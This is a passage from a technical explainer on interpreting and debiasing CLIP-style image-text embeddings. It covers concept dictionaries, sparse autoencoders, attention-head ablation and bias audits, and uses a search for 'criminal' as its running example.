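Suppose someone works out that the four unlabelled axes of the invented example stand for "arrest scene", "man", "mugshot framing" and "other". The same products then tell us much more:

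| Invented image | "Arrest scene" | "Man" | "Mugshot framing" | "Other" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a woman being arrested | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| B: a plain portrait of a man | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |

Removing the portrait's "man" part and leaving its other numbers unchanged would lower its score to 0.40, below the arrest's 0.62. Scaling the shortened embedding back to length one would give 0.50, which is still below the arrest's score. The portrait comes first only because the query's embedding points partly towards "man", although a criminal can be a woman.

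For a real image embedding $v$ and query embedding $t$, both of length one, let $c_i$ be the direction of concept $i$, $w_i$ its weight in the picture, and $r$ whatever the concepts leave out:

$$v=\sum_i w_i c_i+r,\qquad v\cdot t=\sum_i w_i\,(c_i\cdot t)+r\cdot t$$

A concept contributes a lot only if it is strong in the image and its direction is close to the query's. The unnamed remainder $r$ also contributes.

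The four invented axes are at right angles, so there is only one way to split the score between them. Real directions overlap ("man" and "beard", for example), and then many splits fit equally well. Suppose the list of concepts also includes "male inmate", whose direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), is exactly the portrait's embedding. We can then describe the portrait as 0.6 of "man" plus 0.8 of "mugshot framing", or as 1.0 of "male inmate". Both descriptions are exact and both add up to 0.70, but the first is about a type of photograph, while the second describes the man as a prisoner. The explanation therefore depends on which concepts are on the list.

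### A dictionary of caption words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took their concepts from web captions. After removing unsafe material and near-duplicates, they built a dictionary of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M captions. CLIP's text encoder converts each entry into a direction.

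SpLiCE has to build image embeddings out of text embeddings, which the modality gap makes difficult. In COCO, the average cosine similarity is around 0.3 between two random images and between two random captions, but about zero between an image and an unrelated caption. SpLiCE therefore centres the embeddings. It subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then rescales the results to length one. Afterwards, all three average similarities are about zero.

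With $z$ for the centred image and $C$ for the table of centred concepts, SpLiCE looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The first term is small when the concepts rebuild the image embedding well. The second is a penalty that grows with the total weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero, and a typical picture keeps 5 to 20 concepts. In the example above, this penalty would favour "male inmate", with a total weight of 1.0, over "man" plus "mugshot framing", with 1.4. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

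SpLiCE describes pictures and not matches, but it takes only one more step to split a search score. If $\mu$ is the average image embedding and $n$ is the length of $v-\mu$, then

$$v\cdot t=\mu\cdot t+n\sum_i w_i\,(c_i\cdot t)+n\,r\cdot t$$

The first term is the same for every picture in the collection, so it can't affect the ranking. The second is the list of concept contributions that we want. Before computing it for "criminal", a tester should remove "criminal", "felon" and similar words from the dictionary. Otherwise the method may list "criminal" as a concept in the portrait, which only restates that the portrait matches the query.

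### What the dictionary turned up

Bhalla and colleagues applied SpLiCE to whole sets of pictures by adding up the concepts found in each picture. In CIFAR100, a set of small labelled photographs, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The only clothing among the top 50 for "man" was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In this case, the concepts matched what was visible in the pictures, and the bias was in the dataset.

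For pictures of people in kimonos, by contrast, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. The concept must therefore come from CLIP rather than the pictures, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned it from its training captions. For crime, "handcuffs" in the decomposition of an arrest photo would be an accurate description, while "prisoner" in the decomposition of an ordinary portrait would be an association like "doll". The list of concepts looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to check it against the pictures.

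The method also identified features that a heat map doesn't show well. It listed "macro shot" for one picture, "blackandwhite bw" for another, and the words printed on a sign for a third.

Deleting a concept, as with "man" in the invented portrait, also works on real embeddings. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits of celebrities, CLIP's accuracy at identifying who wore glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Someone could delete "mugshot" the same way from every portrait in a collection, then search again for "criminal".

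### The part without a name

With 20 to 35 concepts per picture, SpLiCE kept most of CLIP's classification accuracy. It scored 66% on a scene recognition test, compared with 67% for the full embeddings, and 83% on a test with everyday objects, compared with 92%. But the rebuilt embeddings were not very close to the originals. Measured by cosine similarity, embeddings rebuilt from caption words were often no closer than those rebuilt from a dictionary of random directions.

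Bhalla and colleagues explain this by saying that the words capture the meaning of a picture and miss only "noise" such as camera position and lighting. This is less reassuring for "criminal" than for most uses, because Hausladen and colleagues found that lighting affects CLIP's social judgments of a face. Part of the reason for a portrait's rank could well be in the remainder, so a tester should report how much of the score the remainder contributes. If the named concepts add up to 0.02 and the remainder to 0.05, the list of concepts leaves most of the score unexplained.

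CLIP's embeddings may also not be sums of simpler parts. To check, the researchers placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and compared its embedding with the closest weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The weights were nearly equal, as expected, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.76, so the combined image's embedding was roughly, but not exactly, a sum of the other two.

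### Directions that a network finds for itself

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a dictionary of words, because it learns its own directions from a large number of embeddings. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version like this, for an embedding $x$:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_0)+b\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_0$$

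The first matrix turns the 512 numbers of a CLIP embedding into 8,192 feature strengths. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix holds one direction per feature, and it rebuilds the embedding by adding the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ and $b_0$ until the rebuilt $\hat x$ is as close to $x$ as possible. No one specifies what each feature should represent, but the limit of 32 at a time is meant to make each one represent something that recurs in the data.

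People then have to name the features, commonly by giving each one the word whose CLIP embedding lies closest to its direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fire truck, whose embedding breaks down into features such as "ladder" and "red paint". Each feature adds to the score for a label according to its strength and how well its direction agrees with the label's text embedding. In a search, feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i\cdot t)$ to the score, where $z_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its direction and $t$ is the query's text embedding.

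The rare concepts in such a list may depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different random starting point. They matched the features across runs as closely as they could and measured how similar the directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 features that accounted for about 99% of all activation. Common features, such as "red" or "two women", appeared in every run, while rare ones, such as "yaks", did not. Handcuffs and mugshots are rare in most collections of photographs, so a feature for either might appear in one run but not the next.

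An autoencoder also fits only the model it was trained on. Morelli and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), 19% of the features active in the original CLIP were still active. A search service that has fine-tuned CLIP on its own pictures would need a new autoencoder.

### One concept, two features

Ideally, a single feature, say "mugshot", would be active both for the query "criminal" and for the portrait, and would link the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that this almost never happens. They trained autoencoders on images and captions together, for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and another model, AIMv2, and gave each feature a modality score:

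$$m_i=\frac{\text{average strength on images}}{\text{average strength on images}+\text{average strength on texts}}$$

A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only texts do. In all four models, nearly all the activation came from features with scores close to 0 or 1. The query and the portrait have almost no features in common.

This doesn't stop the score from splitting, since an image feature and a text feature can have similar directions without being the same feature. But the result is a table of pairs and no longer a simple list. Leaving aside the constants and the error in rebuilding the embeddings,

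$$v\cdot t\approx\sum_i\sum_j z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Suppose a text feature for crime words has a strength of 0.5, an image feature for bearded men has a strength of 0.4, and the cosine similarity of their directions is 0.3. The pair then adds 0.06 to the score. Papadimitriou and colleagues use a "bridge score" to find the pairs that do most to connect images with their captions. It multiplies how strongly two features are active together, averaged over matching images and captions, by the similarity of their directions. The result is the pair's average contribution to the score of a true match. An image feature for surfboards, for example, connects to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. For "criminal", it matters which image features its text features connect to, and whether any of them describe people's faces.

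There are at least two reasons for the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues point to the TopK step. A direction may have little to do with whether the input is a picture or a text, but if pictures consistently score slightly higher on it, they are the inputs that pass this step. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the directions themselves differ. They trained one autoencoder on images and another on captions, then looked for features that were active on matching pairs. One pair of features responded to policemen, the closest concept to crime in any of this work. Their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.50, which means they are 60 degrees apart. The researchers found similar differences in four models, including SigLIP 2.

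If the word "policeman" and images of one point in such different directions, an autoencoder rebuilds the embeddings best by giving each its own feature. A shared feature would have to use the direction halfway between them, which by Lee and colleagues' formula loses $(1-0.50)/2$, or a quarter, of the feature's squared strength on each side. The mismatch also casts doubt on SpLiCE, which describes images using text directions, because centring moves all the image embeddings by the same amount and can't correct differences that vary between concepts. Some of what Bhalla and colleagues regard as noise may be meaning that the text directions miss.

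The split can also make the features' names inaccurate. Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, and asked which features it relied on. With an ordinary autoencoder, those features had names such as "golden retriever" and "cactus". This is probably because the naming method picks the word closest to an image-only feature, and even that word may be far from it. A feature named "thug" or "mugshot" could be just as badly named.

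### Getting images and texts to share

Kaushik and colleagues changed the training so that an image and its caption would use the same features. Their extra penalty, with $z_i$ and $u_i$ for the strengths of feature $i$ on the image and the caption, is

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+u_i^2}$$

If the image has a strength of 3 on one feature and the caption a strength of 4 on another, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If both use the same feature, the penalty is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. The researchers also blocked a random selection of features at each step, using the same selection for the image and the caption so that both were limited to the same remaining features. For the blonde-hair classifier, the new autoencoder gave names such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman". These names make sense, and they also showed that the classifier was partly responding to gender, a known flaw of that set of photographs.

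Using only the feature strengths, the new autoencoder classified 37.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, up from 30.3% for the ordinary one, but CLIP's own embeddings were still much more accurate, at 68.6%.

Lee and colleagues instead kept their two autoencoders separate and matched up the features afterwards, by finding the pairing with the highest total correlation. They tested each method by searching COCO with captions and comparing feature strengths alone:

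| Method | Correct picture came first |
|---|---|
| One autoencoder for images and texts | 3.4% |
| The same, with the penalty of Kaushik and colleagues | 4.3% |
| Two autoencoders, features not matched | 0.0% |
| Two autoencoders, features matched afterwards | 11.4% |

Matching helps a great deal, but a description that ranks the right picture first about one time in nine leaves out much of what the ranking depends on. It may identify the main links between a query and a picture, but it can't explain why one portrait came 3rd and a very similar one came 30th.

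### Building the features into the model

All these methods analyze a model that has already been trained. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a new one whose embeddings are sparse from the start. It made two main changes to CLIP's usual training, widening the embedding 72 times, from 768 numbers to 55,296, and replacing every negative number in it with zero. In the resulting model, trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, 0.66% of the numbers are nonzero for a typical input. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) had already replaced negative numbers with zero, but in a small network that takes CLIP's outputs as its input.

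The sparse model averaged 75.6% on six classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained as a baseline, although sparsity is usually expected to make a model worse. It was slightly worse at search, ranking the right picture first for 43.7% of COCO captions, compared with 45.5% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. If so, searches for portraits should suffer less. The sparse model's wider embedding also makes its image encoder 14% larger, which may explain some of its good results.

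To measure how coherent the features are, the researchers used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the similarity among the pictures that activated each one. On ImageNet, the average similarity was 0.549, and 0.559 for an even sparser version. Two published autoencoders scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the average for the whole dataset was 0.485, so the differences are modest. Most of the features in the sparser version respond to both images and texts, which is more important for explaining searches.

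In such a model, a real version of the invented table can be computed, because the query and the image share the same axes and the score is exactly the sum of the products. No product can be negative, but an unrelated feature can still lower the score indirectly, because it makes the image embedding longer and scaling to length one then shrinks the other values. Qin and colleagues name each axis by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and noting which words activate that axis most.

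Some feature names fit better than others. The words that most activate a "British" feature are mainly names of cities, while its pictures include banknotes, buildings and food. Another feature responds to the word "conjunctivitis" and to pictures of eye make-up, perhaps because the model confuses the two. A "criminal" feature might likewise respond to the right words but the wrong faces, which would be easy to check by looking at its top pictures. The result would apply only to Sparse CLIP. Qin and colleagues say their findings don't carry over directly to ordinary CLIP models, the ones search services have been using.

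### Models with a word for every number

Other researchers built retrieval models in which each number in the embedding belongs to a word from the beginning. In *Unified Lexical Representation for Interpretable Visual-Language Alignment* (2024), the vocabulary has 17,149 entries, and both the query and the picture receive a weight for each one. Nguyen, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learned Sparse Retrieval with Probabilistic Expansion Control*, convert the finished embeddings of an existing model into word weights, which is much cheaper than training from scratch. *Sparse and Dense Retrievers Learn Better Together* (2025) computes the weights from an ordinary embedding $h$ with

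$$z=\log\big(1+\max(0,f(h))\big)$$

where $f$ is a small network with one output per word. Negative outputs become zero, and the logarithm stops any single word from dominating: an output of 1 becomes a weight of 0.69, and an output of 10 becomes only 2.40. The score compares the two lists word by word. A portrait might match "criminal" through the weight of "criminal" itself, or through "police" or "jail" if the query activates those words too.

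The word labels are convenient, but the weights may not keep the meaning of their words. *Concepts Complement Dense Semantics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method in *Sparse and Dense Retrievers Learn Better Together* trains the word weights to produce good rankings, not to describe the picture. The model can thus use the weight for a word such as "therefore", or a fragment such as "##ism", to encode anything that improves the ranking. An explanation that lists the top words could then be nonsense or, worse, seem sensible by accident.

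Their own model, GRASP, learns to predict which concepts a picture or caption contains, from a list that a language model extracted from the captions. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, that list has 4,046 entries. The prediction task keeps the descriptions short, with about 4.6% of the entries active for a picture, compared with 40% without the task. The concepts alone put the right picture first for only 26.1% of captions, compared with 79.8% for the model's ordinary embedding and 80.8% for the two together, so the concepts that people can read contribute little to GRASP's ranking. In the older model, the word weights alone reached 78.6%, but their meaning is less certain.

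*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) applies a similar idea to SigLIP 2. It runs a sparse autoencoder on each patch of a picture, treats the active features as words, and ranks pictures with the keyword-search formula BM25. The query is another picture, so this system can show which visual features two portraits share, but not what links either of them to a typed word.

### Has anyone decomposed "criminal"?

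The published examples are about dogs, surfboards, blonde hair and fire trucks, and none of this work appears to have split a portrait's score for a crime-related query into concepts. Researchers can download and explore trained autoencoders for SigLIP 2, but there seems to be no published concept decomposition for Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

A first attempt could use SpLiCE to break down the difference between a portrait's scores for "criminal" and "person" into contributions from individual concepts. Because the concepts' directions overlap, it would be wise to repeat the calculation with several dictionaries and keep only the concepts that appear in every result. The contributions would also predict the effect of editing the portrait. If "beard" is estimated to add 0.02 to the difference, removing the beard should lower the difference by about 0.02.

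## Which parts of the network carry the association?

Concept decomposition starts from finished embeddings. It can suggest that "beard" added to a portrait's score for "criminal", but it can't show which of CLIP's layers encoded the beard. Researchers study the network's neurons and attention heads to find that out.

### Neurons that respond to an idea

A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and low for others. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

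The more troubling neurons listed in OpenAI's announcement of the work include a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

The researchers used two older techniques to find out what a neuron responds to. In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an artificial picture to raise the neuron's activation, and the resulting picture shows what activates the neuron most strongly. The other technique is to run a large set of real pictures through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most.

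Those top pictures show only what activates the neuron most strongly, and Goh and colleagues noticed that a neuron sometimes behaves quite differently at medium activation. An ordinary portrait that moderately activates the "Middle East" neuron may therefore do so for a reason that the top pictures don't show. A better check is to sample pictures at every level of activation. The team did this for a few neurons, labelling more than 1,500 images by hand.

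The images that most activate a neuron also don't show whether it affects the score for a particular query. To find out, someone has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the score changes. OpenAI did this with a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

Not every idea has its own neuron. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. Even if nobody finds a "criminal" neuron, the association could still be spread over many neurons.

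### The embedding as a sum

Goh and colleagues studied a convolutional network, an older design. Most later work concerns CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so the final embedding is the sum of the contributions of every part. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to separate the embedding into those contributions.

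A layer contains several attention heads, followed by a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately and holds the neurons. Write $z_0$ for the starting numbers at the position that collects the summary, $P$ for the learned matrix that turns the summary into an embedding, $c_{l,h}$ for the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ for that of the layer's MLP. Before scaling to length one, the image embedding is

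$$v=Pz_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l$$

Each head's contribution is itself a sum over the patches of the picture:

$$c_{l,h}=\sum_i \alpha_i\,P\,W_{l,h}\,z_i$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the numbers at patch $i$ when they enter the layer, $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that the summary position gives to the patch, and $W_{l,h}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head and stays the same for every picture. (CLIP also normalises the total before applying $P$. For any one picture this amounts to a fixed rescaling and shift, so the sum still works.)

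Multiplying every term by the query's embedding splits the score for "criminal" among the parts. In this invented example, the right-hand columns matter more than the size of a part's contribution:

| Part of the image encoder | Contribution to this portrait's score | Average over the collection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that responds to faces | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
| Head that responds to clothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
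| Head that responds to colour | 0.03 | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.22 | +0.03 |

The face head adds twice as much to this portrait's score as the colour head does, but it adds nearly as much to every other portrait's score, so most of this portrait's lead comes from the colour head. Replacing the colour head's contribution with its average (mean ablation) would lower the portrait's score to 0.23.

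Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average, to see which parts matter. In ViT-L/14, a CLIP model with 24 layers of 16 heads each, ablating all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but ablating those four as well reduced accuracy drastically. So most of the direct contribution to the embedding comes from the 64 heads in the last four layers, out of 384 in total.

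### Labelling the heads

The heads' contributions lie in the same space as text embeddings, so text can describe them. Gandelsman and colleagues' method, TextSpan, starts with a pool of 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT helped to write, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". It runs many pictures through the model and records one head's contribution to each picture's embedding. It then takes the dot product of each sentence's embedding with each contribution, and picks the sentence whose results vary most from picture to picture. That sentence describes the main thing the head distinguishes. TextSpan removes the sentence's direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, and repeats the search up to 60 times.

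For some heads, the top sentences consistently shared one theme, such as colours, shapes, textures, places or the number of objects. One head's top sentences all named letters of the alphabet, which fits CLIP's sensitivity to writing in pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites separate work that also found letter-reading heads in the late layers. When the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that its 60 sentences could express and averaged out the rest, accuracy was still 72.8%.

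TextSpan doesn't find a clear role for every head. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have none, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that some heads may have a clear role only in combination. For "criminal", TextSpan can't label a head "mugshots" if no sentence in the pool mentions them, or if too few of the pictures show them.

A person also has to read the sentences and decide what the head does. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) used ChatGPT for this step in several CLIP models, with five hand-labelled heads as examples. It also measured how entangled the heads' roles are in each model. The score was about 0.35 for the two larger models and between 0.44 and 0.54 for the four smaller ones, so labels are probably cleaner in large models.

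Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, split each head further without using any images. They applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest directions, to the matrix $W_{l,h}$. This gives 64 directions per head in ViT-L/14, and the researchers described each with a few words from a dictionary. They described one direction in the last layer as shades of red and another, in layer 20, as pairs of things, such as "two girls" and "two credit cards". The directions hardly changed when the researchers fine-tuned the model. This helps anyone studying a search service's own version of CLIP, since many of a sparse autoencoder's features stop activating after fine-tuning.

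### Back to neurons

MLPs contribute little to the embedding directly, but their neurons can still affect it through the attention heads in later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied this indirect effect in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They found that each neuron significantly affected fewer than 2% of images, and that the effect usually pointed in one direction, which a set of words could describe.

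The words often had little to do with one another. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To show that such overlaps matter, the researchers collected words that important neurons wrongly linked to a label, then had an image generator add those things to pictures of something else. In the most successful test, with dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when the researchers chose the neurons at random. In the other four tests, it misclassified between 5 and 8. A portrait's score for "criminal" might similarly rise because the picture contains something whose only link to crime is a shared neuron.

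Heads can mix concepts too. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examines the same kind of network as Goh and colleagues did, which has a single attention layer at the end, with only a few heads for everything CLIP has learned. It therefore analyses neuron-head pairs, which are easier to interpret than either a neuron or a head alone.

### Four heads and the word "doctor"

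In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the sum over heads to look for gender and age bias. They tested an open ViT-L/14 model, trained on two billion image-text pairs from the web, on 25,416 pictures of people in 42 occupations. The model chose the correct occupation for 64.3% of the pictures.

For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all images and compared the result with text embeddings for the occupation and for words such as "man" and "woman". They flagged a head if it was clearly closer to one demographic description than to the others and was also somewhat related to the occupation. In a separate check, they added the occupations and demographic groups to TextSpan's pool. A high score on such a ranking may not measure bias, so they then averaged out the flagged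 heads to see whether the model's choices changed.

Their measure of bias is Cramér's V. For pictures of people in one occupation, it compares the labels that men received with the labels that women received. With $\chi^2$ for the usual statistic of how far the counts depart from equal rates, and $N$ for the number of pictures, the formula for two genders is

$$V=\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$$

The measure is 0 if both genders receive each label at the same rate and 1 if gender fully determines the label. The researchers averaged it over the occupations with a statistically significant gender difference, which initially numbered 19.

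| Heads averaged out | Gender V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| The four flagged heads | 0.362 | 64.72% |
| Four random heads from the same layers, average of 10 draws | 0.381 | 64.16% |

The fall in V is small. If there were only two labels and equal numbers of men and women, a V of 0.381 would mean that 69% of the men and 31% of the women got the first label. A V of 0.362 would mean 68% and 32%.

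The random draws varied by only about 0.002, so the flagged heads almost certainly do something that most heads in those layers don't. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because accuracy varied by 0.27 percentage points across random draws.

However, the size of the effect is probably overstated. The researchers tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging heads and kept the one that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy, using the same pictures on which they report the effect. They reply that the search chose thresholds, not heads, but the thresholds determine which heads are flagged. They did no such search for the random heads. Choosing the thresholds on half the pictures and measuring V on the other half would have shown whether the effect was overstated.

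For some occupations the change was much larger than the average. The model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors "nurse" and 13.4% "doctor". Averaging out the four heads changed these figures to 55.3% and 29.6%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the change. TextSpan's labels for that head included "A photo of a woman". But accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, because the same signal had also helped the model recognise them. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend ablation for diagnosis rather than as a fix.

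The age association was harder to trace to particular heads. Averaging out three flagged heads moved the age measure only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards but 44.8% of older ones, and the ablation slightly increased this bias, although the pictures included only 29 older guards. Age information may be spread over many parts of the network, or the ranking may have missed the heads that carry it.

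None of this shows which heads raise a portrait's score for "criminal". The study tested occupations, gender and age, not crime words or race, and it tested classification, not search. But the same steps would work with crime words.

### What does removal show?

Suppose that replacing a head's output with its average moves a photo of a man from 5th place to 500th for "criminal". The image encoder never receives the query, so the head can only add information about the picture, such as "male" or "grey backdrop", in a direction that happens to align with the query's embedding. The drop in rank therefore doesn't show that the head contains the association.

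*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines CLIP on Waterbirds, a test that pastes water birds and land birds onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify water birds shown on land. The paper found one set of heads that mattered for recognising the background and another that tied the background to the type of bird. Averaging out the first set badly damaged CLIP's ability to name the background, while averaging out the second did much less damage. The paper found no such separation for gender, so the heads that bias the choice of occupation appear to be the ones that recognise gender. Removing them also removes information needed for a search such as "a woman in a red coat".

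The ablation also replaces only one term of the final sum and leaves the rest unchanged, including anything the head passed on to later layers. If later layers can respond to the change, they may make up for the loss. In their work on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out all the neurons in one layer and let the rest of the network respond, and accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged out only what those neurons contributed through later attention heads, and held everything else fixed, accuracy was 29.6%. The layer seems much more important under the second method. And since only late heads write much to the output directly, much earlier layers may have extracted the information attributed to a late head.

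Random heads are therefore an essential comparison, and results can depend on how researchers use them. On Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads that TextSpan had linked with places. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out the best of five random sets of ten heads also raised it, to 57.7%. Yeo and colleagues repeated the TextSpan approach and got 61.8%, up from 44.5%. They point out that people may disagree about which heads TextSpan's sentences describe. Gentile and colleagues reached 70.6% by removing only the background-related directions within heads. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy slightly.

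### Correcting heads instead of removing them

Yeo and colleagues' own method, Locate-Then-Correct, doesn't require anyone to read sentences. It uses pictures that go against a stereotype, such as women in occupations that CLIP links with men, and compares which heads contribute most when CLIP gets the occupation wrong and when it gets it right. The method treats heads that feature more in the errors as biased and averages them out. It strengthens those that feature more in the correct answers, along directions that correspond to visible differences between the occupations, as described by GPT-4o.

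They chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested the result on 152 others. This table gives the gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where it was largest:

| Treatment | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Average out the biased heads | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Average out and strengthen random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
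| Average out the biased heads and strengthen the useful ones | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |

The full method works best, but treating random heads reduced the gap by more than averaging out the biased ones did. The random treatment gave about half to 85% of the full method's improvement, depending on the model, so much of the benefit must come from adding information about the occupations, whichever heads receive it. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the treated heads were responsible for the bias. The random treatment did worse on average across all the occupations, and in ViT-L/14 it left more bias than no treatment.

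Attributing a result to a particular head should lead to narrower predictions. If a "male" head raised the score of a man's portrait for "criminal", replacing that head's output with its average should lower the portrait's score for "criminal" more than its score for "person". The replacement should have little effect on a search for "red bicycle", and doing the same to random heads from the same layer shouldn't produce the same pattern.

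### A search that included "criminal"

Yeo and colleagues also searched 10,954 FairFace portraits using ten descriptions, including "criminal", "lawful", "evil" and "friendly", and looked at the top 1,000 results for each. They averaged out the heads they had already found with the occupation pictures, so they couldn't have picked heads to suit this test.

MaxSkew, averaged over the ten words, fell from 0.313 to 0.168 in ViT-B/16, which corresponds to the more common gender's share of the results falling from about 68% to about 59%. The share fell from about 68% to 65% in ViT-L/14, and from 57% to 56% in ViT-H/14. The heads that matter for occupations therefore also affect searches for words about character, at least in the smallest model.

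This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a search for "criminal" with heads removed from the model. The published figures combine all ten words, so the results for "criminal" could have changed more than the average, or less, or even become more uneven. The test covered gender but not race.

Gentile and colleagues' results suggest that such edits may do little to make search results safer. They suppressed the directions they had linked with nudity and violence, then searched a mixed collection using captions of unsafe pictures, aiming to retrieve a safe counterpart instead. The counterpart appeared in the top ten for 29.5% of the captions, compared with 29.3% before the edit. With Safe-CLIP, a model that other researchers had retrained for this purpose, the figure was 46.3%.

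### When one bias shrinks and another grows

Altering a model to reduce one bias can reveal what else its results depended on. Of the four models Hamidieh and colleagues audited, the gender-debiased one had the least gender bias, but its results were the least even by race. It associated the word "terrorist" even more strongly with Middle Eastern men than OpenAI's original CLIP did, and less strongly with Middle Eastern women, so the gender gap widened for this group.

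Associations with flattering words also changed. The original model associated "ambitious" and "rich" more with East Asian faces than with White ones. In the debiased model, the association with White faces was much stronger, and the gap between White men and White women was smaller. Much of the apparent reduction in gender bias may therefore have come from White faces.

Hamidieh and colleagues compare this to earlier findings in computer vision, where a model that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on others. If that is right, removing gender from an explanation of a "criminal" search doesn't make what remains neutral. But the debiased model is a ViT-B/16, which cuts images into smaller patches than the ViT-B/32 they compared it with, so some of the differences may have existed before debiasing. The same ViT-B/16 without debiasing would have been a better baseline.

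### The query's side of the score

An, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the debiased model in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. The method puts a few learned embeddings in front of the text query and leaves both encoders unchanged. Changing the query can therefore change the ranking a great deal, even when the image encoder's heads stay the same.

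In the invented example with four axes, the "man" axis adds 0.30 to the portrait's score because the query's value of 0.5 is multiplied by the picture's value of 0.6. Setting either value to zero removes the whole 0.30, so it makes little sense to ask which encoder holds the association. However, changing the image encoder affects every search, while a change to the query's embedding affects only that one.

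An and colleagues tested both sides. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of each encoder and looked for features that were active for at least 90% of the samples of one gender but not for the other. They switched these off and searched FairFace with 25 stereotypical phrases. The table gives the gender MaxSkew, multiplied by 100:

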